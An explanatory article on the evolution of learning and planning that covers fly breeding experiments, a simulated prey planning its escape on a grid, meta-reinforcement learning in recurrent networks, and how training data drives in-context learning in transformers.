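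Mery also bred flies in conditions where the same fruit was good in every generation (q = 1). A fixed preference should then beat learning, yet the flies' learning ability still improved. This is probably because the calculation compares a learner with an animal that already has the right preference, and these flies didn't have one. Kawecki gives their initial inborn preference as about 57 per cent for orange and 40 per cent for pineapple. Learning can make up for a weak preference until a strong one evolves. The chance to learn also affected how quickly the inborn preference evolved, which is relevant to genetic assimilation, the process by which selection makes a trait inborn that individuals once had to acquire.

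### Which associations animals learn

Selection can also make some things easier to learn than others, which is called prepared learning. In 1966, for example, Garcia and Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet taste if sickness followed it, but not if a shock to the feet followed it. Experimenters rely on this readiness when they use lithium chloride, which causes sickness, to devalue a food.

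Dunlap and Stephens (2009) noted in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that there were few hard facts about how learning evolves. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), they tested a simple model with an experiment on when selection favours a readiness to learn particular associations. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired a bad taste with colour or with smell for dozens of generations of flies. The associations that had been reliable over those generations shaped what the flies could learn.

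As with the food choices above, if smell identifies the bad food 90 per cent of the time and colour only 50 per cent, a fly that learns from smells chooses well nine times in ten, while one that learns from colours does no better than guessing. Selection should therefore improve learning about smells but not about colours. Mery and Kawecki's flies improved more broadly, but they chose between two fruits in the dark, and their breeding never made one sense more reliable than another. Researchers can't check this explanation by giving both sets of flies the same tests, because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut during the pandemic.

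### What learning costs

Caged flies evolved to learn better within a couple of dozen generations, so wild flies clearly had the genetic variation needed. Kawecki suggests that wild flies had not already evolved this ability because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them.

The clearest disadvantage of better learning appears when food is short. Mery and Kawecki put larvae from each population into vials with larvae of a white-eyed strain and too little food. Flies from the control populations made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, but flies from the learning populations made up only about 55 per cent in theirs. Crossing the populations with one another did not change this result, which rules out inbreeding as the cause. The larvae had nothing to learn in this test, so the flies have this disadvantage whether or not they ever use their ability to learn.

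Flies bred to learn better also aged faster, with females living 15 per cent less long than controls and males 10 per cent. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. In another experiment, flies bred to develop on very poor food also became worse learners. Because selection for either learning or long life reduces the other, the trade-off is unlikely to be an accident of one set of populations. But Kawecki doubts that the effect on ageing matters much in nature, where flies rarely live long enough to grow old.

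Using the ability to learn can also reduce reproduction. In another of Mery's experiments, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies kept in similar conditions with nothing to learn.

With plenty of food, the better learners matched the controls in survival to adulthood, growth and egg-laying when young. The disadvantage of learning therefore depends on the environment, just as the benefit does. In the earlier calculation, if the ability to learn reduced a learner's success by 10 per cent, the learner would get 14.4 instead of 16 and the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.72. If larvae were as short of food as in the competition test, the disadvantage could easily exceed the 15 per cent advantage that Mery estimated.

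### Planning during a chase

The evidence about planning comes from a simulation rather than a breeding experiment. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal trying to reach a refuge on a 15-by-15 grid before a predator caught it. The prey always started in the same place, at least 14 moves from the refuge, and the predator started in a random cell. The predator chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. On average, it was one and a half times as fast as the prey.

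Before each move, a planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search to simulate its own possible moves and the predator's responses. When the predator was out of sight, the prey considered where it might be. Mugan and MacIver set how many future states the prey could simulate, up to 5,000. Even the best planner looked only about six moves ahead, because six moves in four directions already give 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences.

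A habitual prey chose from a set of complete routes that had each brought a planning prey to safety. It favoured routes that had worked well before, and followed the one it chose to the end even if the predator moved into its path. Because the routes came from the planner, both kinds of prey had access to the same successful solutions, so a difference in survival would show how much it helped to adjust the route along the way.

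The first simulations represented open water without obstacles, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. The further it could see, the more it gained from simulating more states. Yet at every visual range, habitual prey survived about as often as prey that simulated 5,000 states. The successful routes were simple and similar, and mostly followed the edge of the grid. Planning helped the prey find a good route, but after that, repeating it was enough. Selection or practice could also produce such a route, and many real animals keep to edges when threatened.

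Mugan and MacIver represented land by adding obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, but otherwise let the prey see the whole grid. They generated 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, measured by entropy, and ran 50 chases from each of five predator positions. If entropy is in bits, obstacles filled about 8 to 15 per cent of the cells in the middle range and about 32 per cent at the highest level.

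| Setting | Successful routes | Survival of planning and habitual prey |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid, sight of one to five cells | Much alike | No significant difference at any visual range |
| Little clutter (entropy 0 to 0.3) | Much alike | No significant difference |
| Moderate clutter (0.4 to 0.6) | Varied, with hiding and luring | Planning prey survived significantly more often |
| Heavy clutter (0.7 to 0.9) | Much alike | No significant difference |

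In moderate clutter, several routes could lead to safety, and the best one depended on what the predator did next. Prey that planned might wait behind an obstacle, moving back and forth, or draw the predator one way and then go the other, while prey that relied on habit ran their chosen route whatever the predator did. In heavy clutter there were few ways through, so a stored route was again good enough.

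Clutter alone did not make planning worthwhile. When Mugan and MacIver took the layouts with the most varied routes and cut the prey's sight to one, three or five cells, planning prey did no better than habitual prey that could see normally. The planning prey often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes, because they planned for an average of the places it might be.

A third kind of prey planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas of the grid. In poorly connected parts, such as dead ends and corridors, it followed stored routes. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned before every move. This fits Keramati and colleagues' idea that an animal should plan only where planning is likely to improve its choice, although the simulated prey used a rule about the layout and did not weigh the drawbacks of planning.

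### What the simulated prey already knew

All the prey had a complete map of the grid and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal would have to learn both, and exploring would expose it to predators. In terms of the earlier calculation, the simulation leaves c out when it compares planning with habit. If exploration took up much of an animal's life, or the obstacles moved before it had learned where they were, planning with a map could lose its advantage.

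This suggests that, for planning to be useful, the layout must stay the same long enough for the animal to learn it, while events within it, here the predator's movements, must vary too much for any stored route to work. Stephens's distinction between timescales also applies within a single life. An animal whose food and dangers stay in the same places can plan when it arrives in a new territory, then let the best routes become habits. Mugan and MacIver think planning probably first evolved in situations like this, perhaps in early mammals that found their way by smell.

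The simulated predator also waited for the prey to finish planning, however many states the prey examined. Longer sight therefore gave the prey better information but no extra time to think, whereas much of the argument about land is that an animal that sees a predator from further away has longer to decide. Making planning take time in the simulation could strengthen the case for a link between planning and long sight, because an animal that spots a predator late wouldn't have time to plan. It would also make planning less useful overall.

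A more serious limitation is that the habitual prey could not react to the predator after setting off. An animal can react without planning. A model-free learner could store a value for each move in each combination of its own position and the predator's, then change course whenever the predator moved. An open grid has 225 × 225, or about 50,000, such combinations, so learning them all by trial and error would take an enormous number of chases, most of which a real animal could not expect to survive. Planning may well beat this kind of learner too, but the simulation did not test that. It shows that in moderate clutter, a prey that keeps adjusting to the predator does better than one that replays a route.

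### From the grid to the move onto land

Vertebrates began to invade land about 380 million years ago, and because air is much clearer than water, they could see about 100 times further. Mugan and MacIver propose that this longer view, together with patchy vegetation, gave land animals a benefit from planning that fish had mostly lacked. They specify which pattern of variation should matter, so their proposal avoids Desmond's criticism of the environmental complexity thesis.

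To connect the grids with real places, they used lacunarity, a measure of how uneven the gaps in a landscape are. They sorted the simulated layouts into three groups that matched published values for coastal water, land, and crowded underwater habitats such as coral reefs. Planning clearly beat habit in the land group, but did not beat it significantly in either water group. However, the groups' ranges overlap. They contain 70, 139 and 42 layouts, a total of 251 from only 200 layouts, so some counted as both land and water. The advantage within the land group came from layouts with clusters of open and closed ground, as in a savanna, so dense forest and bare plains would favour planning no more than a reef does.

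An advantage in a simulation is also only part of an evolutionary explanation. For planning to evolve, ancestral animals must have varied in their ability to plan, offspring must have inherited some of that variation, and the benefit must have outweighed the disadvantages of a larger or faster brain. Mery and Kawecki could test the equivalent conditions for learning by breeding flies and measuring what the flies lost. Nobody can do that with the first land vertebrates, and Mugan and MacIver say only that there may be a link.

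Living animals fit the proposal in some respects. Birds and mammals that hunt by sight use cover and anticipate where their prey will go, while most studies of underwater predators and prey describe quick, stereotyped reactions. Among invertebrates, the best evidence of planning comes from jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, and both have unusually sharp eyes. But cephalopods live in water, as do the groupers and moray eels that hunt together.

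Reptiles are harder to explain. Many live on land and see well, and there is evidence that they have mental maps of their surroundings, but less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning also needs a large brain and the fast neural computation that comes with warm blood, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps an animal looks ahead. If they are right, long-range vision and patchy habitats made planning useful to many animals that never evolved much ability to plan.

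## How meta-reinforcement learning produces adaptive inner learners

In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, they alternated which fruit was bitter between generations, and the flies evolved to learn within hours which one to avoid. Programmers can give an artificial network a similar history through meta-reinforcement learning, training it on many related tasks until it can improve at an unfamiliar one from its own experience. Its weights stay fixed while it improves, so the algorithm that trained it can't be producing the new learning.

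Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, described the method at about the same time. Both used recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and can therefore serve as a memory. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a family of tasks and clear the network's internal activity.
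2. Let the network act. At each step, its input includes its own previous action and the reward that followed.
3. Use an ordinary model-free algorithm to adjust the weights, so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely.
4. Repeat with thousands of other tasks from the family.
5. Freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks.

Training adjusts the weights θ to increase the expected return over the whole family:

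J(θ) = Σ D(m) × E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T | m, θ]

Here D(m) is the probability of drawing task m, T is the number of steps the network spends on it, and γ again discounts later rewards. The network uses the same weights for every task and receives no task label. If different tasks need different actions, it can score well only by identifying which task it has, whereas a fixed preference would do just as well if one action were best in all of them.

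Duan and colleagues let the network attempt each task several times and cleared its activity only when the task changed. Because the return covered all the attempts, exploring on the first could lead to more reward on the rest. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective implicitly encourages exploration, so programmers don't have to write a rule for it.

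### Learning without changing the weights

The simplest tasks are two-armed bandits, named after slot machines. Suppose one lever delivers a pellet on 75 per cent of presses and the other on 25 per cent, and the better lever varies at random from task to task. Wang and colleagues used a family like this. An ideal learner needs to remember only one number, e. It adds 1 to e after a pellet from the left lever or a failure on the right, and subtracts 1 after the opposite results. A pellet is three times as likely from the better lever, so

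P(left is better) = 3ᵉ / (1 + 3ᵉ)

The table follows this learner through an invented series of trials.

| Trial | Lever pressed | Result | e afterwards | P(left is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Pellet | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Left | Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Left | Nothing | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Right | Pellet | −2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Right | Nothing | −1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Right | Pellet | −2 | 0.10 |

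The learner switches to the right lever on trial 4, although it has never pressed that lever, because its failures on the left lever are evidence for the right one. A recurrent network can do the same if its weights encode the rule for updating e and its activity holds the current value of e. The single-weight network described earlier could change its preference only by changing its weight.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues set each lever's chance of reward independently, between 0 and 1. They trained networks for 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each and then tested them with frozen weights. The best networks did better than two standard hand-written algorithms but worse than Gittins indices, a method that gives the optimal choices for this problem. When the researchers removed the reward from the networks' input, performance fell to chance.

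Duan and colleagues compared their networks with a wider range of hand-designed methods. Their test problems included randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions, where each action also affects which state comes next.

| Problem | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 presses | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 levers, 500 presses | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
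| Random environments, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random environments, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

The figures are average total rewards. The networks did best when time was short, perhaps because they stopped exploring sooner. Their weakness on long problems seems to come from the outer loop, because when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method on bandits, it performed as well as that method. So the network could implement a better learner than the one reinforcement learning had produced.

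The inner learner can also adapt much faster than the algorithm that produced it. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) tested a network on a bandit task whose reward odds were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. The network adjusted its choices faster in volatile periods, as people do. Its effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 the researchers used to train it.

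In 2016, Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test, based on an experiment by Harry Harlow. Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After many such pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object to choose in a new pair. Wang and colleagues' version used photographs that the network had never seen. From the second trial on, successful networks always chose the rewarded picture, whichever they had chosen first. But even with the best architecture and settings, only 43 per cent of training runs produced such a network. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so a suitable family of tasks doesn't guarantee a good inner learner.

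Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the brain contains a similar pair of loops, in which dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex and the activity of that network then does the fast learning. Experiments by Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023) fit this proposal. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), learning across sessions in these experiments relied on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on its activity.

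### The two-step task

A network might learn quickly from reward without predicting what its actions lead to. To test for prediction, Wang and colleagues used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to distinguish model-based from model-free choice. The player first chooses between A and B. In the 2018 version, A leads to place *a* 80 per cent of the time and to place *b* otherwise, while B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

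The informative case is a reward after a rare transition. Suppose the player chooses A, lands in *b* and finds a reward there. With invented starting values of 0.5 for everything and a learning rate of 0.5, a model-free player raises the value of A to 0.75, leaves B at 0.5 and chooses A again. A model-based player raises the value of *b* to 0.75 and then calculates

V(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

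V(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

so it switches to B. The two kinds of player also differ after a rare transition without a reward.

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
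| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats the choice |

Real players follow these patterns only as tendencies, so researchers compare how often they repeat a choice in each case.

The networks in both the 2016 and 2018 studies showed the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained them. In 2018 the researchers also examined the networks' reward prediction errors, the gaps between the reward a network predicted and the reward it received. These errors closely tracked those of a planning algorithm and had almost no relation to the features unique to a model-free algorithm's errors.

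### Simple plans or sophisticated habits?

The two-step pattern is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated players that produced it without predicting the results of their actions. One of them simply used the last trial as a cue:

- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
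- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

A player that chose A, landed in *b* by a rare transition and found a reward would switch to B, as a planner would. The other three cases also match the model-based column. Yet this player has only four fixed responses, which model-free learning can acquire with enough practice and which don't need to change when the rewards swap places.

Another of their simulated players combined evidence from many trials to estimate which place was currently better, much like the ideal learner in the bandit example. It had a fixed response to each estimate, choosing A if *a* seemed better and B if *b* did. Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state strategy because the player infers a hidden fact about the world. It earned about as much as the model-based player. It has knowledge of the world, but it never works out where A or B will lead.

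Akam and colleagues expected sophisticated habits to develop only after long experience. People in the standard experiments do about 200 trials, after experimenters explain the task to them. Wang and colleagues' 2018 network trained on a million trials (10,000 episodes of 100 trials each) with no explanation. By this reasoning, a meta-trained network is much more likely than a human volunteer to have learned a sophisticated habit.

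Wang and colleagues suspected in 2016 that their network worked in a way like this. In 2018 they examined how trials further back affected its choices. The player with four responses responds only to the most recent trial, whereas the network's choices also reflected earlier ones, so it can't have been using those four responses alone. But the influence of past trials fades gradually for both the latent-state player and a planner, so this result doesn't distinguish them. The prediction errors don't either, because the planning algorithm used for comparison also tracked which place was currently better.

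Akam and colleagues could distinguish planners from latent-state players by fitting a model of each strategy to the choices and comparing the fits. This took large simulated datasets, and they warned that it would be harder with real subjects. With networks, researchers can run as many trials as they want. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, fitted several kinds of model to networks trained on the task. Latent-state and model-based models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model correctly predicted the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. With further training, the networks' activity also came to resemble a latent-state representation more closely. This is a conference abstract with few details, but it supports the suspicion that the networks were not planning.

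Another test changes where the first choices lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. If A now usually leads to *b*, the response "after a reward in *b*, choose B" becomes wrong. A planner can learn the new transitions and recalculate.

If the swaps occur throughout training, a network could learn to recognise four hidden conditions, one for each combination of rewards and transitions, and attach a response to each. A stricter test would freeze the weights first and then introduce a pattern of transitions that was absent from training. Passing would be good evidence that the network could use new knowledge about consequences, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a network that plans could still fail if its model treats the transitions as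 permanent.

The two-step task may also be too small for planning to help. It has only two hidden conditions and two responses, so a planner gains nothing over a player that has learned which response goes with which condition. In work by Ilin and colleagues (2007), recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, which calculates each position's value from the values of the positions it leads to. Wang and colleagues cite this work and suggest that more varied tasks can produce something closer to explicit planning, and that many learned procedures will fall between model-based and model-free control.

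### Why training approximates Bayesian learning

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al., 2019) gives a more general account of what these networks learn. Its theory implies that a network that fully optimised the meta-learning objective would be Bayes-optimal, meaning that it would act as well as possible given the probabilities of the tasks in its family and the evidence so far.

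The reason is easiest to see with the two levers that pay 75 and 25 per cent. Suppose the network presses left on the first trial of 1,000 episodes. The left lever is better in about 500 of them, and it delivers a pellet in about 375 of those. It also delivers a pellet in about 125 of the other 500. So after a first pellet from the left lever, that lever is the better one in 375 out of 500 cases, or 75 per cent. Training scores the network's next press across all 500 cases at once, and the press that does best on average is the one a Bayesian would choose. In general, the weight that each task should have after a given history of actions and rewards is

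P(m | history) = D(m) × P(history | m) / Σ D(m′) × P(history | m′)

where P(history | m) is the chance of those results in task m, given the actions taken. Nobody has to program this formula into the network. The training episodes occur in these proportions anyway.

Real training might stop short of the optimum, so *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested networks on 14 problems with known optimal solutions. Ten required the network to predict the next observation, and four were two-armed bandits. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. Separate training runs started out differently but converged on the optimum.

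Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks reached their choices in a similar way to an optimal player. For a bandit with independent levers, an optimal player need only remember how many successes and failures each lever has had. The researchers learned a mapping from these counts to the network's internal activity, and another back, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. The outputs matched closely, which suggests that the networks kept something equivalent to the counts. This match is more informative than the similarity of the internal states, which is weak evidence by itself because untrained networks often scored about as well on that measure.

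This account also makes the two-step task results less surprising. The latent-state player combines evidence about the hidden condition and then chooses the best action for it, as Bayes-optimality requires in that task. A planner could behave equally well, so optimal behaviour on a small family of tasks doesn't show whether the network predicts the consequences of its actions.

### When a task falls outside the family

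Bayes-optimality applies only to the family of tasks the network was trained on. If the family excludes a task m, D(m) is 0, and by the formula no amount of evidence can raise m's probability above 0.

Suppose the ideal learner from the bandit trace meets a left lever that gives a pellet 60 per cent of the time and a right lever that gives one 90 per cent of the time. It assumes that one lever is good and the other bad, so it treats each pellet from the left lever as evidence against the right. That reasoning would be correct if the levers were like those in its training. Here, if it chooses at random whenever e is 0, it will eventually settle permanently on the left lever in about one run in six, and then get an average of 0.3 fewer pellets per press than the right lever would give.

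Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in 2016. Networks trained on pairs of levers whose chances of reward added up to 1 did worse on independent levers than networks trained on those. Networks trained on independent levers also did worse on the linked pairs, because they hadn't learned that a failure on one lever was evidence for the other.

But trained networks can still do well on tasks that differ somewhat from those in training. Networks trained on pairs of levers that gave rewards 25 and 75 per cent of the time did well when the better lever's reward rate could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. They also handled pairs with rates of 40 and 60 per cent about as well as networks trained on those pairs. Networks trained only on these difficult pairs did relatively badly on the wider range. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on episodes of 20 steps and showed examples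 in which they continued to behave almost optimally for 30. The theory doesn't predict how far networks will generalise, since many different networks could be optimal on the training tasks but behave differently on others.

### Discovering the learning rule itself

In all these experiments, people wrote the algorithm that adjusted the weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) noted that researchers had developed such update rules by hand over many years, and that it remained an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the rules' basic concepts. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, an outer loop discovered the rule.

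A population of agents trained in many complex environments. Each agent changed its own weights according to the current learning rule, which determines how an agent updates both its policy and a set of predictions. An outer loop improved the rule using the agents' accumulated experience. An agent using a rule discovered this way keeps changing its weights as it learns, whereas Wang and Duan's networks adapt with frozen weights.

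According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the discovered rule Disco57 outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. It also worked on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. Another rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did better still. So the variety of environments in the outer loop seems to affect the quality of the learning rule that the loop finds, just as the family of tasks affects what a recurrent network learns.

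The discovered predictions contained information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's own choices would become, which is more than a single stored value for each action. However, an agent could predict that a large reward is coming without representing what the reward consists of or which action would produce it. The result shows that an outer loop can find a very effective way of learning from reward, but it doesn't show whether the agents that use it choose by looking ahead.

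### Reward as evidence and the length of an episode

Reward has two roles in meta-reinforcement learning. During training, the algorithm uses it to change the network's weights, and the network also receives it as an input. Once the weights are frozen, reward is only an input, which the network uses as evidence about which action suits the task. If programmers reversed the sign of this input throughout training, but still adjusted the weights to increase the real reward, the network would presumably learn to favour the lever with the lower input values.

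In one of their 2018 simulations, Wang and colleagues replaced the network's reward input with the reward prediction error, and the network performed similarly on the earlier tasks. They then artificially raised or lowered that signal after particular choices. This changed the network's preferences regardless of the reward it had actually earned, even though its weights stayed fixed. In an earlier experiment, artificially stimulating or blocking dopamine had changed animals' preferences in a similar way.

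Some of the learned behaviour does look like pursuing a more distant aim. In another 2016 experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a network eleven levers and five presses. One of the first ten levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever paid 5. The trained network pressed the eleventh lever first, then the best lever four times, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the first ten levers without the clue would earn 11 on average.

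The network gave up immediate reward for information, but it may not have planned to do so. The informative lever was in the same position in every episode, so the network could have simply pressed it first every time and then given a stored response to each of the ten possible clues. The value of the clue also depended on the length of the episode. If episodes had lasted only one press, the network would have learned to avoid the informative lever, because that lever gives an average reward of 0.55, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4.

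Duan and colleagues' maze task rewarded looking further ahead. A network had several attempts to find a target in the same maze and could use what it learned on one attempt in the next. When it moved to another maze, the programmers cleared its activity, which erased what it had found out about the old one. Training did not favor sacrificing reward in one maze to gain more in another, because the network's actions in the first could not affect the second. The network carried over a way of finding targets in mazes of that kind, but not an aim that extended beyond the current maze.

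## When an outer loop builds a learner and when it stores the answer

Training a network on many tasks may fix one response in its weights instead of producing a learner. This can happen when one response does well enough on nearly all the tasks, or when each task ends before the network could find a better one. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out when each outcome should occur and checks whether trained networks match those predictions.

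Their task has two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The risky lever gives an average reward of μ, and each episode has a new μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σl. The agent gets T presses per episode, which Lange and Sprekeler call its lifetime. A larger σp makes the risky lever better more often. A larger σl means the agent needs more presses to learn which lever is better, so they treat σl as a measure of the task's complexity.

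An agent with a fixed response presses the safe lever every time and earns 0. A learner presses the risky lever n times, forms an estimate μ̂ of its average, and stays with it only if μ̂ is above 0. The learner can expect to earn

−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

The risky lever loses 1 per press on average, so n exploratory presses lose n on average. The rest of the formula is what the learner earns from its remaining presses, averaged over the possible values of μ. If no n makes the total positive, the fixed response is best. The table applies the formula to some invented values.

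| σp | σl | Lifetime T | Best n | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 22 | 25 |

When σp is 0.5, the risky lever is better in only about 2 per cent of episodes, so it isn't worth trying. When σp is 1, it is better in 16 per cent, and a single press is worthwhile if it reveals μ and the agent has 100 presses. But if payments are very noisy, learning μ would use up too many of those presses. With σp at 1 and σl at 3, the best n is 0 until the lifetime reaches about 370 presses and then jumps to 9, because the agent learns almost nothing from one or two noisy payments.

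A fixed response can be best even where adapting would be very useful, if the agent would learn too slowly to benefit, as with an animal that makes only a few choices in its life. However, the formula assumes that the agent decides on n in advance. Exploration would be worthwhile in more cases if the agent could stop exploring after a few heavy losses.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks by meta-reinforcement learning on many combinations of σp, σl and T. They tested the networks in episodes where the safe lever was better, so every press of the risky lever counted as exploration. The networks also split into two groups, one that explored and one that always chose the safe lever, and the boundary between them moved with the lifetime as the theory predicted.

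Near the boundary, the outcome depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points on a task where learning was slightly better than the fixed response. Some networks learned to explore, while others never pressed the risky lever. A network that stops pressing it no longer gets the occasional good results that would reinforce exploring, which may be why training doesn't correct the mistake. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly.

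The lifetime mattered in a navigation task too. In a six-by-six grid, a small reward stayed in one place, a medium reward could be in any of five places, and a large one in any of eleven. After reaching a reward, the agent went back to its starting corner and could collect the same reward again. Networks trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. With longer lifetimes, they searched for the medium reward, and with the longest, for the large one. Networks did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one used in training.

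Networks that had found the large reward took a shorter route back to it, and switched to the small reward when too little time remained to reach the large one. Lange and Sprekeler call this behaviour model-based. But the networks received the time as an input, so they could have learned a fixed rule for the end of an episode, much like the sophisticated habits that Akam and colleagues describe.

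### Training data that favour in-context learning

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their prompt, even if their developers didn't train them to do so. This is called in-context learning, and it uses information in the current input without changing the model's weights. In-weights learning stores answers in the weights during training. Most language models are transformers, networks that can compare each item in their input directly with earlier ones. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for features of the training data that lead to one kind of learning or the other.

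The network was trained on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. It saw eight drawings with their labels and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could also copy the label from there.

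Two tests distinguished the strategies. To test in-context learning, the experimenters showed the network two characters it had never seen and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1. To test in-weights learning, they asked for the label of a familiar character that didn't appear among the eight examples.

More bursty sequences led to more in-context and less in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 up to 12,800 (with rotated and reflected copies) made each one rarer and had the same effect. In-context learning also increased when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when its drawings varied more. The last result surprised the researchers because variation makes a character harder to recognise, but it seems to have made memorising labels harder still.

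Most of these networks relied on one strategy or the other. To get both, the researchers made some characters much more common than others, so that the character of rank x appeared in proportion to 1/x^α. When α was 1, roughly its value for words in natural languages, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters made up about 29 per cent of appearances. The networks memorised those ten and used the context for new characters. At higher values of α, in-context learning declined.

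Chan and colleagues could not get recurrent networks to learn in context from the same data, even after matching their size to the transformers and trying many settings. Wang's and Duan's recurrent networks had learned within an episode, but their tasks kept changing, so memorised answers wouldn't have worked. An architecture that can acquire the ability to learn from its input may therefore not do so when it can memorise answers instead.

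### In-context learning can disappear again

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued most of their runs to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared and then gradually faded, while in-weights learning slowly increased, even though every training sequence contained the right label and copying it would always have worked. The training loss, a measure of the network's error, kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the change.

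Singh and colleagues suggest that copying was slightly imprecise because a transformer's attention is always spread over several items. Training still improves a network that always picks the right label, as long as it gives that label a probability below 1. The usual loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and 0.001 when it is 0.999. If memorised labels eventually allow a higher probability than copying does, training will continue to favour them.

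Training on more characters and on a moderately skewed distribution of them delayed the loss of in-context learning. Wider networks also lost it more slowly, but deeper ones did not. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the loss for as long as the researchers trained, though the loss returned if the penalty was too strong. The penalty worked when applied to the layers thought to store facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers, which supports the researchers' suggestion that the two strategies compete for space in the network. They didn't test large language models, and they note that natural language has both of the data properties that delay the loss.

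The strategy that takes over can combine memorisation with use of the prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers on prompts that each contained two labelled drawings of characters. By the end of training, the networks chose the correct label 98.7 per cent of the time when it appeared beside the wrong character, but did hardly better than chance when it was missing from the prompt. They had memorised which label belonged to each character but used the prompt to narrow down the options.

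This hybrid strategy used the same second layer as in-context learning, and the change came from the first layer. Because they shared a layer, the two strategies could help each other as well as displace each other. When the researchers shuffled the labels between prompts, so that only in-context learning could work, networks starting from scratch struggled to learn it. Networks given the second layer of one already trained to use the hybrid strategy picked up in-context learning quickly. In-context learning also lasted when one drawing in the prompt was identical to the one the network had to label, which made copying more precise.

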